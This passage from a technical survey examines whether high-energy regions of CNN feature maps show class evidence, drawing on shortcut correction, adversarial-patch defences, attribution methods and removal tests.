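where the second sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring locations. Concentration is 0 for a uniform map and 1 for a map with all its value at one location. Fragmentation is high when neighbouring values differ sharply, as they do in a map made up of isolated spots.

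SRCD improved most of the methods that Wan and colleagues added it to. On a version of ImageNet with uneven class sizes, it raised the overall accuracy of five methods by 0.2 to 1.3 points and their accuracy on the rarest classes by 1.4 to 3.8 points. A fixed teacher map that highlighted the centre of the image reduced accuracy, so the benefit doesn't come from favouring the centre.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that shortcuts became weaker, so Wan and colleagues also used Pascal VOC, which has hand-drawn object outlines. They kept only photographs with a single label, which also avoids the problem of several objects. SRCD raised the ratio of the map's value on the object to its value on the background from 0.85 to 1.56, while accuracy rose from 78.4% to 83.2%. The object's share of the map therefore rose from 46% to 61%, leaving 39% on the background.

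The two parts of the score, fragmentation and concentration, seem to help only when used together. With one of the methods on the uneven ImageNet, SRCD raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. Fragmentation alone gave 54.0% and concentration alone gave 53.6%, both slightly worse than not using SRCD, so a concentrated map is evidently not a reliable sign of a good one.

Wan and colleagues justify the score by arguing that shortcuts tend to produce scattered or diffuse maps. This is reasonable for sea or grass, but a watermark is small and solid. We can test the formulas on made-up 14 × 14 maps, each with its value spread evenly over one region away from the border.

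| Region | Concentration | Fragmentation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside an 8 × 8 object | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| The 8 × 8 object | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| A 3 × 3 watermark | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| A single location | 1.00 | 4.00 | −3.00 |

The score ranks the object above the background, as intended, but it ranks the watermark above the object. Only watermarks of 2 × 2 locations or smaller score below the object, because of the fragmentation term. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their score may penalise large objects, objects with disconnected parts and some valid evidence in fine-grained classification, but they don't discuss compact shortcuts.

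This matters only if one of the common classes relies on a watermark, but having plenty of photographs doesn't rule that out. The networks that learned the "carton" shortcut trained on the full ImageNet, where cartons aren't rare. Wan and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of training, the share of the map on a shortcut moves steadily from its starting value $a_0$ towards the teacher's value $a_T$:

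$$a(t) = a_T + e^{-2t}(a_0 - a_T)$$

The formula can either reduce or increase reliance on a watermark. If the teacher map has 60% of its value on the watermark and the rare class's map starts with 20%, training increases that reliance.

### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small image region designed to make a network predict the wrong class. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that location vectors at such a patch usually have far higher energy than those elsewhere in the image.

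They attribute this to average pooling. A location in a deep feature map can in theory respond to most of the picture, but in practice responds mainly to pixels near the centre of its receptive field. A small patch therefore substantially changes only a few location vectors, and these must outweigh all the others in the average. If the patch changes $n$ of the $N$ location vectors equally and leaves the rest unchanged, Yu and colleagues' argument implies that each change must be longer than about $N/(\sqrt{2}\,n)$ times the average energy of the original image. For 9 of 49 locations, that is 3.8 times the average.

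In reality the effect fades gradually with distance. Allowing for this, the largest change in a ResNet-50 was estimated to be at least 2.2, and the measured value was above that in 99.2% of the test images. The effect also builds up with depth. The change at the patch was about equal to the average energy early in the network and 3.4 times the average at the end.

Their defence limits every location's energy to a multiple $\alpha$ of the map's average energy $\bar{E}$:

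$$x_u \;\rightarrow\; x_u \,\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\alpha \bar{E}}{E_u}\right)$$

This shortens the longest vectors without changing their direction. Yu and colleagues apply it after every block of the network. The table gives ImageNet accuracy with $\alpha = 1.1$ against patches designed with knowledge of the defence.

| Network | Ordinary images, no clipping (%) | Ordinary images, clipping (%) | Images with a patch, no clipping (%) | Images with a patch, clipping (%) |
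|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 0.3 | 59.6 |
| Inception-V3 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 0.4 | 59.6 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6 | 65.5 | 4.7 | 49.5 |

The gain on images with a patch is large, but the results on ordinary images are more informative about energy as a proxy. This setting limits every location to 1.1 times the average energy, which almost eliminates the peaks that an energy map would highlight, yet ResNet-50 loses only 2.8 points. The height of the peaks therefore can't matter much for classifying most photographs. The content at those locations may still matter, because clipping preserves its direction. Clipping also leaves weak locations weak, so it doesn't remove all differences in energy.

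By contrast, an older defence that masks the most salient part of the image cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary images to 42.4% in Yu and colleagues' tests, because it often masks part of the real object. That defence uses a saliency map rather than energy, so the result doesn't show how erasing high-energy locations would affect accuracy.

Clipping can fail when the object's own features have little energy. In one photograph of chocolate sauce, the patch still caused a misclassification after clipping. Yu and colleagues suggest that the sauce has too little texture to produce strong features. The discriminative evidence in this image was probably in a low-energy region.

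Xiang and colleagues' PatchGuard defence looks for suspiciously concentrated evidence separately for each class. It computes each location's contribution to the class and sets negative contributions to zero. It then removes the window with the largest total and adds up what remains. It predicts the class with the most remaining evidence.

Suppose the true class has contributions of 3, 3, 2 and 2 at four locations, while a patch contributes 40 to a wrong class at one location and the background contributes 1 to it at another. Before masking, the wrong class wins by 41 to 10. PatchGuard removes from each class only the region with the strongest evidence for that class. With a window of one location, this leaves 7 for the true class and 1 for the wrong one. An energy-based mask would remove the same locations for every class, and it could remove a high-energy region, such as a wheel, that favours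 no class in particular.

Masking the strongest window treats a genuine distinguishing mark the same way as an adversarial patch. If only a spot of colour identifies a bird, the mask removes the evidence for the correct answer. Xiang and colleagues found that removing a few locations rarely changes the prediction on ordinary images, but they didn't test on fine-grained datasets such as CUB-200-2011.

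PatchGuard also needs a network in which each location depends on only a small part of the image, so that a patch can't affect many locations. With receptive fields 17 pixels wide, it classified 55.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. For 32.3% of photographs, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the classification was correct and would stay correct with any patch covering up to 1% of the image. This figure isn't comparable with the 59.6% for clipping, which measures success only against particular attacks.

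### Evidence from units that do not fire

Evidence can also be present where there is no energy. Shrikumar and colleagues argue that a ReLU can carry information when it does not fire. Their method, DeepLIFT, aims to measure this by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a chosen reference input.

In one example, a small network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one ReLU unit. At the reference, where both inputs are 0, the unit's activation is 2 and the output is 0.5. When both inputs are −1, the unit's activation is 0 and the output is 0.1. A small change to either input then has no effect, so a gradient-based method would assign no importance to either, even though the inputs lowered the output by 0.4 by turning the unit off. DeepLIFT attributes a third of this drop to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$, or about −0.13 and −0.27.

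The same reasoning applies to a class that differs from its rival by lacking a mark. Imagine two bird species with identical plumage, except that species A has a white wing bar and species B doesn't. The network has a plumage channel with a value of 5 for both birds, and a wing-bar channel with a value of 3 for A and 0 for B. The plumage weight is 1 for both species, the wing-bar weight is 1 for A and −1 for B, and B has a bias of 2. Leaving out pooling, the logits are:

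| Photograph | Channel values | Logit for A | Logit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | (5, 3) | 8 | 4 |
| Species B | (5, 0) | 5 | 7 |

The network classifies both birds correctly. In the photograph of B, all the energy comes from the plumage, which adds equally to both species' scores. The missing wing bar distinguishes B, but its channel is at zero and adds no energy. A map of margin contributions would be blank, because B's lead of 2 comes from the bias.

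With the photograph of A as the reference, DeepLIFT does identify the evidence. B's margin over A rises from −4 to 2, and DeepLIFT attributes the whole increase of 6 to the wing-bar channel's fall from 3 to 0. But if both channels are zero in the reference, the wing-bar channel hasn't changed, so DeepLIFT attributes nothing to it. Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank image as the reference for photographs, and a wing-bar detector would probably output zero for that image too.

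One could adapt energy similarly by measuring each channel's distance from its average instead of from zero. The missing wing bar would then add to the energy, but so would every other common feature that was absent. The negative-aware norm also uses silent units, but it only counts them, so it doesn't distinguish a missing wing bar from a missing wheel.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show that trained networks use the absence of a feature as evidence. They trained a small CNN to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. Every image also contained 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The trained network has a positive weight from the other colours to the "no green" output and a negative weight from green. On an image without green, the other pixels therefore supply all the activation, and standard explanation methods highlight them. An energy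 map would also highlight them, even though they are equally common in both classes.

Hesse and colleagues looked for content that suppresses a channel in ImageNet networks. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In a ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random one. It fell to 0.03 with a patch chosen because it activates the channel least. In a VGG-19, the averages were 2.98, 2.68 and 0.94.

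The suppressing content often came from similar classes. One channel important for recognising Border Collies responded to features of that breed and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Hesse and colleagues conclude that absences are especially useful in fine-grained classification, where a network has to rule out close alternatives. They base this on a recurring pattern in the channels they inspected and don't measure how much accuracy depends on it. Xiang and colleagues found that negative contributions added little to correct predictions on ordinary images. The two findings are compatible because an absent feature makes no negative contribution to the class it would have counted against.

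A network can also learn to treat the absence of a feature as evidence for a class. Bykov and colleagues found ImageNet classes whose scores reliably fell when they added a Chinese watermark. Hesse and colleagues studied this problem in photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions but not malignant ones. They exaggerated the pattern by adding a coloured patch to every benign training photograph and to no malignant ones. They then tried two ways of training the network not to rely on the patch. The first penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign", and the second also penalises using it as evidence against "malignant".

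| Training | Patches on benign photographs (%) | No patches (%) | Patches on malignant photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99 | 51 | 2 |
| Penalty on evidence for "benign" | 92 | 77 | 41 |
| Both penalties | 89 | 81 | 59 |

The uncorrected network relied almost entirely on the patch. The first penalty removed much of that reliance, but the network still tended to classify photographs without a patch as malignant. With both penalties, accuracy on photographs without patches matched that of a network trained on data without the shortcut.

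An energy map of the uncorrected network might reveal the shortcut on a benign photograph, where the patch is visible. On a malignant photograph, the evidence is the absence of a patch, so the map has no patch to highlight.

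## Testing whether high-energy regions carry the evidence

These examples show how energy can fail as a proxy for evidence, but not how often it fails on ordinary photographs. To find out, we need a separate test for each interpretation of the assumption, because a high-energy region can lie on the object without affecting the output, or affect the output without favouring the right class.

### Three tests

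All three tests use the same region $R$, the $k$ highest-energy locations in the feature map. Using the same $k$ for every image (for example, 5 of the 49 locations in a 7 × 7 grid) makes the results comparable.

The overlap test measures what share of $R$ falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. If a bird fills 40% of the picture, a random location will fall on it 40% of the time, so a hit rate of 60% is only a modest success. Overlap also doesn't depend on the class scores. Kim and colleagues' alignment losses greatly improved the boxes around birds without improving classification.

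The removal test deletes $R$ and records how much the logits change. The margin test also deletes $R$, but compares the true class $y$ with its nearest rival $r$, the wrong class with the highest logit:

$$\Delta M(R) = (z_y - z_r)_{\text{intact}} - (z_y - z_r)_{R\text{ removed}}$$

A positive result means that the region favoured the true class over that rival. The rival should stay the same before and after removal, but another class may overtake both, so it is worth recording the new prediction too. If the feature map goes straight into average pooling and a linear layer, and removal means setting vectors to zero, the result is exactly

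$$\Delta M(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u\in R}(w_y - w_r)\cdot x_u$$

which is the region's total margin contribution. In such a network, the margin test needs only the output weights and a single run of each image.

The car example from earlier has three locations, an initial margin of 1 and only one possible rival. Removing each location in turn gives the following results:

| Location removed | Energy | On the car? | Fall in the logit for A | Fall in the margin |
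|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 6 | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Badge | 2.24 | Yes | 1.67 | 2 |
| Background | 1 | No | −0.33 | −1 |

The wheel has the highest energy and lies on the car, and removing it changes the logit most. But its removal lowers both logits by 2, so the margin and the probabilities do not change. A researcher who recorded only probabilities would therefore conclude that the network does not use the wheel.

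### Regions to compare against

A drop in accuracy after removing $R$ means little by itself, because removing any part of an image can lower accuracy. *AdvBlur* (2025) tested a network that classifies retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease. Masking the regions that Grad-CAM ranked highest reduced average accuracy across three datasets from 68.46% to 58.79%. The paper cites this drop as evidence that those regions are important, but masking random regions of the same total area might have lowered accuracy as much.

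The size of the hidden area also affects the score. *Region-CAM* hides every part of the image where the map exceeds 85% of its maximum, then measures the fall in accuracy and confidence. A map with a broad peak can score better than one with a narrow peak simply because it hides more of the image.

A fair test of energy needs at least four comparison regions, all with the same area as $R$:

| Comparison region | What it helps to determine |
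|---|---|
| Random | Whether removing any region would do as much harm |
| Centred | Whether energy does more than find the middle of the picture |
| Lowest energy | Whether the bottom of the ranking is less important than the top |
| Highest on a class activation map | How much better a ranking that uses the class weights would do |

DFL-CNN's results don't include a comparison with random patches, so they don't show how much its choice of high-energy patches contributes. Random regions should also match $R$ in shape, since removing five scattered cells damages a picture differently from removing one solid block. A comparison with a centred region is also necessary because both high energy and the subjects of photographs tend to be near the middle.

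High-energy regions should beat low-energy ones on the removal test in almost any network. In the last feature map, a location's energy limits how much it can contribute to any logit, so setting a low-energy vector to zero changes little. Success on the margin test is more informative, because a high-energy region can still contribute zero or less to the margin.

A class activation map for the true class would also rank the wheel first, so a map of margin contributions is a useful addition. When removal means setting vectors in the last feature map to zero, the $k$ locations with the highest margin contributions give the largest possible $\Delta M$. One could then report how far energy gets from chance to this maximum:

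$$\frac{\Delta M_{\text{energy}} - \Delta M_{\text{random}}}{\Delta M_{\text{best}} - \Delta M_{\text{random}}}$$

If random regions lower the margin by 0.5 on average, high-energy regions by 1.1 and the best regions by 2.0, energy scores 40%.

### What to put in the gap

Removing a region means filling it with something else, and the choice of fill can change the result. A grey or black square adds edges to the image that can activate filters in the early layers. A blurred copy of the region has no sharp edges but keeps the colour, so a network that recognises a bird by a red patch might still recognise it.

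Setting location vectors to zero avoids artificial edges in the image, but zero isn't neutral either, because it means that no filter responded, and a network can treat the absence of a feature as evidence. In an earlier layer, a block of zeros also affects neighbouring locations through the next convolution, much as zero padding does at the border.

In *Energy-Regularized Spatial Masking*, Devynck, Bouchaffra and colleagues (2026) delete patches of a feature map and then multiply the pooled average by the ratio of total to remaining patches. This keeps the pooled values at their usual size and is equivalent to filling each gap with the average of the remaining patches. A region therefore counts as evidence for a class only if it supports that class more than the rest of the image does.

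In the car example, setting the wheel's vector to zero leaves the margin at 1. With the rescaling, the logits become 2 and 0.5, the margin rises to 1.5, and the probability of A goes from 73% to 82%. The wheel then appears to be evidence against A, because it contributed less to the margin than the average of the other two locations. Both results are valid, but the first measures the wheel's own contribution and the second compares it with that average. A result is more convincing if it holds with several fills.

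### Retraining after removal

A network that has never seen a picture with a hole in it may fail because the hole is unfamiliar. Retraining the network on pictures with the same kind of hole removes this problem, but the test then measures whether the remaining content is enough to learn the classes from, not what the original network relied on. If a bird's head and wing both identify its species, a network retrained without the head can use the wing, even if the original used only the head. The outline of the hole may also reveal the class, for example if it follows the shape of the bird.

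Research on pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it faster, shows how much retraining can repair. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) deleted whole channels from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, cutting its computation to roughly a quarter of the original. The true class was then among the network's five highest scores for 77.8% of images. Five more passes through the training data raised this to 84.5%, compared with 89.3% for the intact network. In an experiment with AlexNet, increasing the number of training updates between deletions from 100 to 1,000 substantially improved the results, even when the researchers chose the channels at random.

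The effect of a deletion can also depend on what has already been deleted. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found that rankings computed once at the start did significantly worse than rankings updated after each deletion. The same could happen with regions. If either headlight is enough to identify a car's model, removing one changes little but makes the other essential. It therefore makes sense to remove regions both individually and cumulatively.

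### Locations and the pixels beneath them

So far, removal could mean either deleting the feature vector at a location or covering the pixels beneath it. These differ because a location in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the image.

A location in a feature map usually gets most of its input from the middle of its receptive field. *SoLA-Vision* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of CNNs in which the influence of the input forms a roughly bell-shaped peak, with a variance that adds up over layers. The width of the peak therefore grows only with the square root of the number of layers. For example, twelve averaging filters of width 3, applied in sequence, have a receptive field 25 cells wide, but about 95% of the weight falls on the central 11 cells. Showing a location's energy at the centre of its receptive field is therefore a reasonable approximation, but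 pixels further out can still matter.

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) describes a network in which the mismatch is easy to measure. The network is VGG-style with a final grid of 14 × 14 locations, and every connection from the bottom nine rows to the next layer is permanently set to zero. The remaining five rows depend only on the top 170 rows of pixels, so the bottom 54 rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, against 71.5% for the same design without the restriction.

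The next test used eight types of heatmap on images of two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower animal mainly in the unseen strip. Each map's score was its L2 norm inside the strip divided by its L2 norm over the whole image. A uniform map would score 49%, the square root of the strip's share of the image area.

| Heatmap | Score on composite photographs (%) | Score on generated pictures (%) |
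|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. If a channel responds to the upper animal and raises the class score, its response to the lower animal also appears on the map, even though that response can't affect the output. EigenCAM, which uses the dominant pattern in the activations and no class weights, highlighted the unseen strip most. Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't test energy maps, but an energy map of this network would also show the lower animal just as if the output could depend on it, because the energy formula doesn't include the connections to later layers.

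HiResCAM weights each location separately, so it correctly gives zero to the nine disconnected rows. But when its heatmap is enlarged to the size of the image, the blank part covers the bottom 61%, although only the bottom 24% has no effect on the network's output. The pixels in between affect the output through locations higher up the grid. A heatmap can therefore leave out pixels that affect the output, as well as highlight irrelevant ones.

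Covering pixels is the more relevant test for methods that crop patches from the image, such as MMAL-Net, because the patch has to be useful without its surroundings. Deleting feature vectors is better for finding out what the later layers use. The two tests should agree if the energy map is to serve both purposes.

Comparing high-energy locations with a visual cue requires a rule for matching the cue's pixels to cells in the feature map. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of how classifiers keep using visual cues after their removal, shrinks a mask of the cue to the size of the grid and selects each cell that the mask covers by at least 25%. This rule can miss small cues. Each cell of ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels, so a 16 × 16 pixel cue inside one cell just meets the threshold. If the same cue is centered on the corner where four cells meet, it covers only about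 6% of each, and the rule selects none of them.

### Which channels matter

Most of the direct evidence on activation as a measure of importance concerns channels. Molchanov and colleagues obtained a reference ranking, which they call the oracle, by deleting each channel in turn and recording the absolute change in the loss. They then checked how well cheaper measures reproduced that ranking. One was the channel's mean activation, on the reasoning that a feature detector with small outputs is unlikely to matter. Another multiplies each activation by the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$:

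$$\Theta_c = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_u \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{u,c}}\,x_{u,c}\right|$$

This estimates how much the loss would change if the channel were set to zero, assuming the loss changes linearly. The table gives rank correlations with the oracle within each layer, averaged over layers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a random ranking scores about 0.

| Network and data | Size of filter weights | Mean activation | Gradient × activation |
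|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Mean activation was a fair guide to which filters were useful in the four networks adapted from ImageNet to classify birds or flowers, but almost useless in the network that still classified ImageNet. One plausible reason is that a network adapted to birds keeps many filters for things such as furniture, which are easy to identify by their low activation. On ImageNet, nearly every filter may have some use, so low activation no longer shows which ones are useless.

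Layer depth also mattered. In the bird network, mean activation and the gradient measure both scored 0.77 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. In the tenth, where DFL-CNN measures energy, mean activation scored 0.59 and the gradient measure 0.66. This is encouraging for energy in deep layers of fine-tuned networks, but the oracle ranks channels by how much deleting them changes the loss, in either direction. It therefore tests whether the network depends on a channel, which is the second reading of the assumption, and not whether the channel favours the right class.

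Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019), in *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, tested channels that are active for a particular class. For each class, they took the 100 training images that CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, classified most confidently. They normalised each channel's largest activation in an image by the channel's mean and counted how often the result passed a threshold. When they set a class's most frequently active channels to zero, accuracy on a sample class fell quickly, while deleting random channels had much less effect.

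This supports the idea that active channels matter, but only for one class, and random channels are a weak comparison because many are probably inactive for that class. Kuwajima and colleagues had to normalise the activations because the channels had such different ranges. The most common activation was 0 in one channel and 38 in another. Raw energy is not normalised, so their result supports measuring unusually strong activation more than it supports measuring energy.

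The gradient measure can also rank locations. Molchanov and colleagues note that Figurnov and colleagues independently developed a similar measure for individual cells of a feature map. Replacing the loss with the margin would give an approximate margin test for layers where the exact formula doesn't apply, such as the tenth layer of VGG-16.

### Activation and relevance

Another way to measure importance is to trace a class score backwards. In layer-wise relevance propagation, each unit receives a share of the score, called its relevance, and passes it down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) extends this method to show which channels a prediction uses and where.

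A feature can be strongly active and still have no relevance. In a hypothetical case, two features feed a ReLU unit with weights 1 and −1. If their activations are 6 and 7, the unit's input is −1 and its output is zero, so neither feature has any relevance through this unit. If their activations are only 3 and 1, the output is 2 and both features receive relevance.

They also measured how closely activation and relevance agree in an intermediate layer of a ResNet. For one strongly activating unit, the correlation across images was 0.547, so stronger activation tended to go with greater relevance. Across all the units of one channel, each at a different location, average activation and average relevance had a correlation of only 0.111. The second figure is a closer test of an energy map because it compares locations. But it covers a single channel, and averaging over images removes the differences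 between locations within any one image.

One channel in VGG-16 shows that strong activation doesn't always mean high relevance. The channel responds to cars and coarse patterns, and its strongest activations come mostly from brightly coloured vehicles. On the image that activated it most, an ambulance, it ranked only 27th in its layer by relevance, with 0.8% of the total. On an alligator, it ranked second, with 5.1%. The network apparently uses the channel more to recognise scaly skin than to recognise vehicles.

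Methods that visualise what a unit has learned have the same problem. *VITAL* (2025) notes that maximising activation does not discourage irrelevant features, and gives an example of irrelevant background activation in ResNet-50. It corrects for this by multiplying activations by their relevance. Relevance is an estimate that depends on the propagation rules, so comparing activation with relevance complements removal tests but can't replace them.

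### Removing regions by energy

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared removing regions ranked by L2 energy with removing random, centred, low-energy and CAM-ranked regions. Devynck and colleagues come closest, but they use "energy" for a different score.

One method divides a 14 × 14 feature map into 49 patches and scales each patch's vector to length 1, which removes its L2 energy. The network then learns a template for redundant background. Patches that resemble the template get a high "energy" score, and the network suppresses them. A second term, used only in training, penalises keeping patches that resemble their neighbours.

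On Food-101, a dataset of photographs of dishes, a small CNN with this layer classified 69.8% of images correctly, against 69.1% without it. To test the ranking, Devynck and colleagues deleted patches in order of score, starting with the most background-like. Accuracy rose until they had removed 20% to 25% of the patches, then declined. It was higher than with random deletion at every stage.

The experiment shows that the direction of a patch's vector, without its length, can be enough to separate useful patches from harmful ones. The paper also reports that its ranking significantly outperforms magnitude-based pruning in deletion tests. To the extent that magnitude resembles L2 energy here, this counts against energy as the best available ranking. But a ranking trained together with the classifier ought to beat one that isn't, and energy could still be much better than chance even if it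 lost that comparison.

### Comparing trained and untrained networks

A quick first check is to compare the map with one from the same network before training. If the two look alike, the map reflects the network's design or the image's brightness more than anything the network has learned.

Li and colleagues ran this check on SoLA-Vision, an image classifier that combines two kinds of attention. Its activation map was noise when the weights were random, but followed the outline of the object when the weights were trained on ImageNet. Both versions had the same normalisation layers, so normalisation alone couldn't explain the pattern. The evidence is one pair of pictures from an attention-based network, and a CNN might behave differently.

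Passing the check shows that training shaped the map, but not that the bright regions help tell classes apart. Training on ImageNet taught VGG-16 to respond to wheels, but those responses don't distinguish a Beetle from other cars. Park and colleagues' network, trained on randomly assigned classes, also learned, but only by memorising its photographs.

An untrained CNN doesn't always produce noise, either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that a filter with random, normally distributed weights of standard deviation $\tau$ responds to an image patch $m$ with a random value whose standard deviation is $\tau\lVert m\rVert$. ReLU removes half of the squared response on average, so for $V$ such filters the expected squared energy is

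$$\mathbb{E}[E^2] = \frac{V\,\tau^2\,\lVert m\rVert^2}{2}$$

Before any training, the first layer's energy is roughly proportional to the norm of the pixel values in each patch. A white bird with pixel values of 0.9 against dark leaves at 0.3 would have about three times the energy of its background, so the energy map would overlap well with the bird's outline. An overlap test should therefore also include an untrained copy of the network as a control.

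### Extreme activations in one direction

A narrower claim has better support. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein et al., 2025) studies concepts in transformers. It represents a concept, such as "animal", by a direction $v$ in the space of token vectors and scores each token $x$ by the dot product $v\cdot x$. Many tokens that lie on an animal score no higher than the background, but a few, called "SuperActivators", score far higher and are a reliable sign that the image contains the concept.

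For a model from the Llama family, using the highest-scoring token to detect concepts gave an F1 of 0.83 on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, asking the model directly. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases found, and its maximum is 1. For most concepts, detection was best when the threshold admitted only the top 5% to 10% of scores from tokens on the concept. A lower threshold admitted more of those tokens but also too much background.

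The few extreme tokens also helped locate concepts. Goldberg and colleagues averaged the extreme tokens in each image and used nine existing methods to map which parts of the image accounted for the resemblance to that average. On COCO, these maps matched the hand-drawn regions at least as well as maps based on the general direction $v$. They also did better in tests that added or deleted the highlighted tokens and measured how the resemblance to the target changed.

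The explanation depends on attention. In a simplified attention layer, a token's new score is

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_m e^{\gamma s_i s_m}}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. High-scoring tokens pay most attention to other high-scoring tokens and so gain most from them. Suppose one token scores 2, another scores 1 and ten background tokens score 0, with both constants equal to 1. After one layer, the scores are about 3.62, 1.87 and 0.25. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.75, and the gap below them from 1 to 1.62. A plain convolutional layer has no step like this, so the result may not carry over to CNNs.

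The score is also closer to a DFL-CNN filter's response than to energy, because it depends on the vector's direction as well as its length. Finding a concept that several classes share, such as a wheel, does not distinguish those classes.
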